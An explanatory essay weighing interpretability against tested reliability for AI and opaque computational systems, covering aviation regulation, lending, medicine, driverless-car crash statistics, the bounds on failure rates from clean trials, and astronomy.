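Aircraft passengers need evidence that a system is safe more than they need written reasons for its decisions. On 10 November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published draft rules on trustworthy AI (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The rules cover systems that assist people or work with them as a team, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). The requirements depend on how much authority a system has and how badly a failure could affect safety (Halldale, *Navigating the Runway*).

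EASA's guidance separates explanation from *learning assurance*, the evidence that a system was trained soundly. For a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image, developers would have to define the operating conditions, such as the kinds of weather and runway, and show that the training data cover them. They would also have to show that the network works on images it wasn't trained on and that small disturbances don't disrupt it.

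How much an explanation should include depends on who needs it. A pilot who is about to land has time for an outline around the runway and a warning that the image is unreliable, but not for a chart of the network's inputs. Engineers and accident investigators need more detail and can study recordings afterwards. None of these explanations requires a network that people can understand in full. For a safety-critical system, producing the evidence about training and testing may well take more work than producing the explanations.

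### Whether the law should require readable models

None of these rules bans black boxes outright. Rudin has proposed banning them for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would require organisations that sell or use a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

Rudin's main argument is that a right to an explanation is weak if the explanation doesn't have to be faithful to the model. The CFPB already requires accurate reasons, but a regulator can check them much more easily when the lender uses a scorecard. A ban on black-box models would also, in principle, reduce accuracy very little, because it would apply only where a readable model did equally well. Lenders have used scorecards for decades, so the method is familiar.

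It is hard to decide when a readable model does as well as a black box. An accurate readable model can be hard to find, and a lender that preferred its black box could search half-heartedly and report that it had found nothing. Regulators would also have to decide how large a loss of accuracy to ignore. Given how well TabPFN-3 predicts loan defaults, lenders may lose meaningful accuracy by switching to a readable model, and the less accurate model would refuse some applicants who would have repaid.

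A ban would also help applicants less than it might seem, because they receive a letter and not the model. The scorecard in the worked example was completely readable, yet it produced two different letters depending on the comparison group. Regulators could fix this more directly by specifying the comparison group for every lender, whatever model it uses.

The reporting rule looks like the better place to start, because it would add little work and would show how much accuracy the lender gains by using a black box. A lender might still submit a poor readable model to make its black box look necessary, so the regulator should be able to have someone else try to build a better one from the same data.

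## When a record of good results is enough

A lender has to give reasons for refusing credit, but people rely on many things that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades without knowing how it worked, and they have long used lithium to steady patients' moods, though why it works is still uncertain. Patients take these drugs because experience and testing show that they help. The strongest case for black-box AI is that a system with an equally good record deserves the same trust.

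### The argument from medicine

In medicine, a convincing explanation can be a worse guide than a test. Surgeons once removed as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying more often than the comparison group. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though most presumably had a plausible theory behind them.

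A patient therefore has good reason to prefer a well-tested black box to a readable model that misses more tumours. But the comparison with drugs also sets a high standard for testing. In a large drug trial, researchers give the drug to randomly chosen patients and compare their outcomes with those of the other patients. A model's accuracy on old hospital records is much weaker evidence. The pneumonia models predicted deaths well, but a hospital that followed them could still have caused deaths by sending asthma patients home. A trial in which a model decided who went home could have exposed this danger without anyone reading the model, but only after some patients had been harmed, so reading the asthma graph was much safer.

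### Reliability as a reason for belief

The philosophical theory of *reliabilism* supports trusting a good record. Under this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied this to computer simulations, which can have too many steps for a person to check. According to their *computational reliabilism*, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation usually gives trustworthy ones.

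The philosopher Alvin Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good espresso today will probably make another tomorrow, while a good espresso from an unreliable machine is luck. But one good cup doesn't show whether the machine is reliable.

Standard reliabilism doesn't require anyone to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek do. They describe four kinds of evidence:

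- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- agreement between models with different structures
- the past successes and failures of the methods involved
- expert judgement, which they consider weak on its own.

This evidence needs support too. For example, if a simulation uses random numbers, someone has to check that the program generating them works. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

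*Against Interpretability* (2020) goes further and disputes whether there is an important black-box problem. People usually want interpretability for some other purpose, such as preventing discrimination, which they may be able to achieve directly. For example, a hospital worried that a model misses more tumours in women than in men can count the missed tumours in each group. This is a useful correction, but it works only for problems someone has thought to check for, and few people would have thought to check whether a pneumonia model underestimated the risk to patients with asthma.

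A high score can also be worthless if the test measures the wrong thing. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) discusses a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photos, and the network had an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found a real pattern in the original photos.

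Durán argues that this accuracy doesn't justify believing the network's classifications. Ptolemy's model of the planets also made accurate predictions, but it was fundamentally wrong about how they move. The labels were flawed too, because the "criminals" were people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. At best, the network learned which faces resembled theirs. Testing it on another 10,000 photos labeled the same way would not have revealed this problem. An explanation that pointed to the curve of someone's mouth would not have revealed it either, unless the reader already doubted that the shape of a mouth can show whether someone is a criminal.

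### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible, a tester can set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

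p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A team that wants to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the team needs about 47,000 trials in total.

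This can make testing the more laborious option. If an expert takes ten minutes to check each answer, 30,000 answers take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. If the engineers then retrain the model, the record is no longer firm evidence about how it performs. A machine-checked proof doesn't need thousands of checked answers because it covers every permitted input, but it applies only to properties that someone has managed to specify.

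The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the cases the system will handle in use. Thirty thousand scans processed without error at one hospital don't establish a failure rate for another hospital with different scanners.

### Driverless cars

People in the United States die in road crashes at a rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles driven. Treating each mile as a trial, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

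Waymo's taxis drove over 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Even if no one had died in a crash involving these taxis, that distance would be slightly too short to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than average.

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they provide much better evidence. Waymo compares its crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, and counts a crash whoever was at fault. It publishes the reductions, and the last two columns here follow from them:

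| Type of crash | Reduction | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% (55 fewer) | About 58 | About 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% (357 fewer) | About 435 | About 78 |
| Any injury | 82% (841 fewer) | About 1,025 | About 185 |

Chance can't explain a gap this large. With three serious crashes, the 95% upper bound on the expected number over the same distance is about eight, still 87% below the human figure. The human figure is an estimate, but it would have to be far too high for the result to reverse.

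These are Waymo's figures about its own cars, but Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind the record has been peer reviewed and that Waymo reports its crashes to federal safety authorities. Quartz also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The record is therefore strong evidence about Waymo's cars in these cities, but much weaker evidence about how they would drive on an unmapped mountain road in snow, or about another company's cars.

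Waymo's system is also not a pure black box, because engineers can inspect and correct its map. In *end-to-end* driving, a neural network learns to turn camera images directly into steering and braking, so engineers have no such part to inspect unless the designers add a map or a list of nearby objects. The crash figures measure the whole car, so they don't show how much the map contributes to safety. But after a crash, an investigator can check whether the map was wrong.

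### What a record leaves out

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, agrees that a record of success matters but thinks scientists are right to want more. Creel distinguishes three things they might want to know about a program:

- which procedure it follows (*functional transparency*)
- how its code carries out the procedure (*structural transparency*)
- what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and data (*run transparency*).

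A system can be transparent in one of Creel's senses but not in the others. For instance, cosmic rays can corrupt the data in telescopes that balloons carry high into the atmosphere, and someone who understood every line of a telescope's code could still miss this. The distinction helps a team control costs, because the team can pay for the kind of transparency its problem requires and leave the rest of the system opaque.

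Some errors stay hidden because the program returns a believable number. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey, a large study of the sky, calculated the same quantities with two standard software packages and got different results. When they looked for the reasons, they found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about. Creel uses this case to show why scientists need structural transparency, and the cosmologists did need to understand the code to fix it. But the case supports Durán and Formanek about equally well, because the cosmologists discovered the problem by comparing outputs.

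A record of good results helps least when something needs repair. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes simulations of the hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the giant black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Astronomers compared the simulations with 11 facts from observations, and no simulation matched all 11. The simulations might leave out some physics, one of the measurements might be wrong, or the calculations might be too imprecise. The astronomers can't tell which, so they don't know what to change. People wrote these simulations from known physics, without machine learning, and they became opaque because they are so complex.

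Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, also note that interpretable software is easier to diagnose and debug. But they accept a black box as a faster substitute for a model that physicists already understand, if it accurately reproduces that model's predictions. If the substitute fails, physicists can go back to the original model.

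A good record can also fail to carry over to new cases. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that this is one of the two main reasons to worry about opacity in medicine, along with opacity's effect on how well doctors and machines make decisions together. Doboszewski and Elder describe a model that learned to estimate the density of matter in the universe to within about 10% from a single simulated galaxy. It failed when researchers tried it on galaxies from a different simulation program. A million more galaxies from the first program would not have revealed the problem, and because the network was opaque, the researchers couldn't easily work out what it had learned.

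### Black holes and asteroids

The Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio telescopes around the world, produced the first image of a black hole's shadow in 2019 from data collected in 2017. An image its scientists published in 2025 used data from 2021. The telescope observes for about a week a year. Planned extensions would raise that to about three months and eventually to the whole year, so the scientists need faster methods of turning data into images, which neural networks could provide.

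Doboszewski and Elder take up Rudin's view that a readable model can usually match a black box's accuracy. On their reading, what the readable model costs is specialist work, because experts have to build their knowledge of the subject into it. That is a serious cost for a project whose experts are already years behind. They propose four conditions for trusting an opaque method instead:

1. Its training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
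2. Scientists keep track of biases that their own choices may have introduced.
3. They test the method in territory that other methods have already explored.
4. In new territory, its results agree with those of independent methods.

The first three are enough for repeated observations of a black hole that astronomers have already imaged, but images sharper than any before also need the fourth.

A search for asteroids in pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope shows how this can work. More than 11,000 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails. A neural network trained on their findings then searched the full archive and flagged 2,487 possible new trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. Almost a third went unconfirmed, which would be too many for a system working alone. But the network worked well for choosing which pictures the scientists should look at, and they didn't need to know how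 it recognised a trail. Their checks could not show how many trails it had missed. To estimate that, someone would have to search a sample of the pictures it didn't flag.

Another method, PRIMO, made an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that was about twice as sharp as the original. It learned from 30,720 simulated pictures how to fill in details that the telescopes can't capture. Doboszewski and Elder don't trust those details, because no independent method can currently confirm them. Although PRIMO is easier to follow than a deep neural network, they would sooner trust an opaque network that repeats a task other methods can check.

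### Where testing alone works

Astronomy is a fairly easy case because mistakes about black holes are unlikely to hurt anyone. Outside science, testing alone works best when a system handles a great many cases, each mistake does little harm, people notice mistakes quickly, and conditions stay much the same. Dictation software is a good example. The user sees a wrong word almost at once and corrects it, so the developer can collect 30,000 trials quickly without hiring experts. An explanation of why the software typed "fifty" when the user said "fifteen" would do little to help the user.

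Lending lacks one of these features, because many of its mistakes are invisible. A lender learns when someone it approved fails to repay, but not whether someone it refused would have repaid. Its record could look excellent while it turned away thousands of good customers. It could find out by approving a few applicants at random from those it would otherwise refuse, but it would lose money on the ones who didn't repay.

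Physicists have the same problem at the Large Hadron Collider, where a sorting system keeps about 100 of every 600 million particle collisions and discards the rest. Creel reports that some physicists called a move to opaque sorting algorithms "a nightmare". If an algorithm threw away the first signs of a new particle, nobody would know. Keeping a random sample of the discarded collisions would reveal common mistakes, but it would almost certainly miss a very rare particle.

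Testing alone is also a poor choice when a single failure could be a disaster. If a chemical plant can tolerate only one failure in a million uses of its control system, its engineers need three million trials without a failure, which they can't safely run on the plant itself. They can run the trials in a simulator, but then they have to show that the simulator is realistic. Engineers still need to test a readable controller, but reading it can help them decide which situations to test first.

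Even a long record goes out of date when conditions change. Fraudsters alter their methods once a bank starts catching them, and hospitals buy new scanners. The usual remedy is to keep checking a random sample of cases. If an expert checks 300 a month at ten minutes each, the work takes 50 hours, and finding no failures rules out a failure rate much above 1%. But if the rate rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, that month's sample would still have about a 74% chance of containing no failures.
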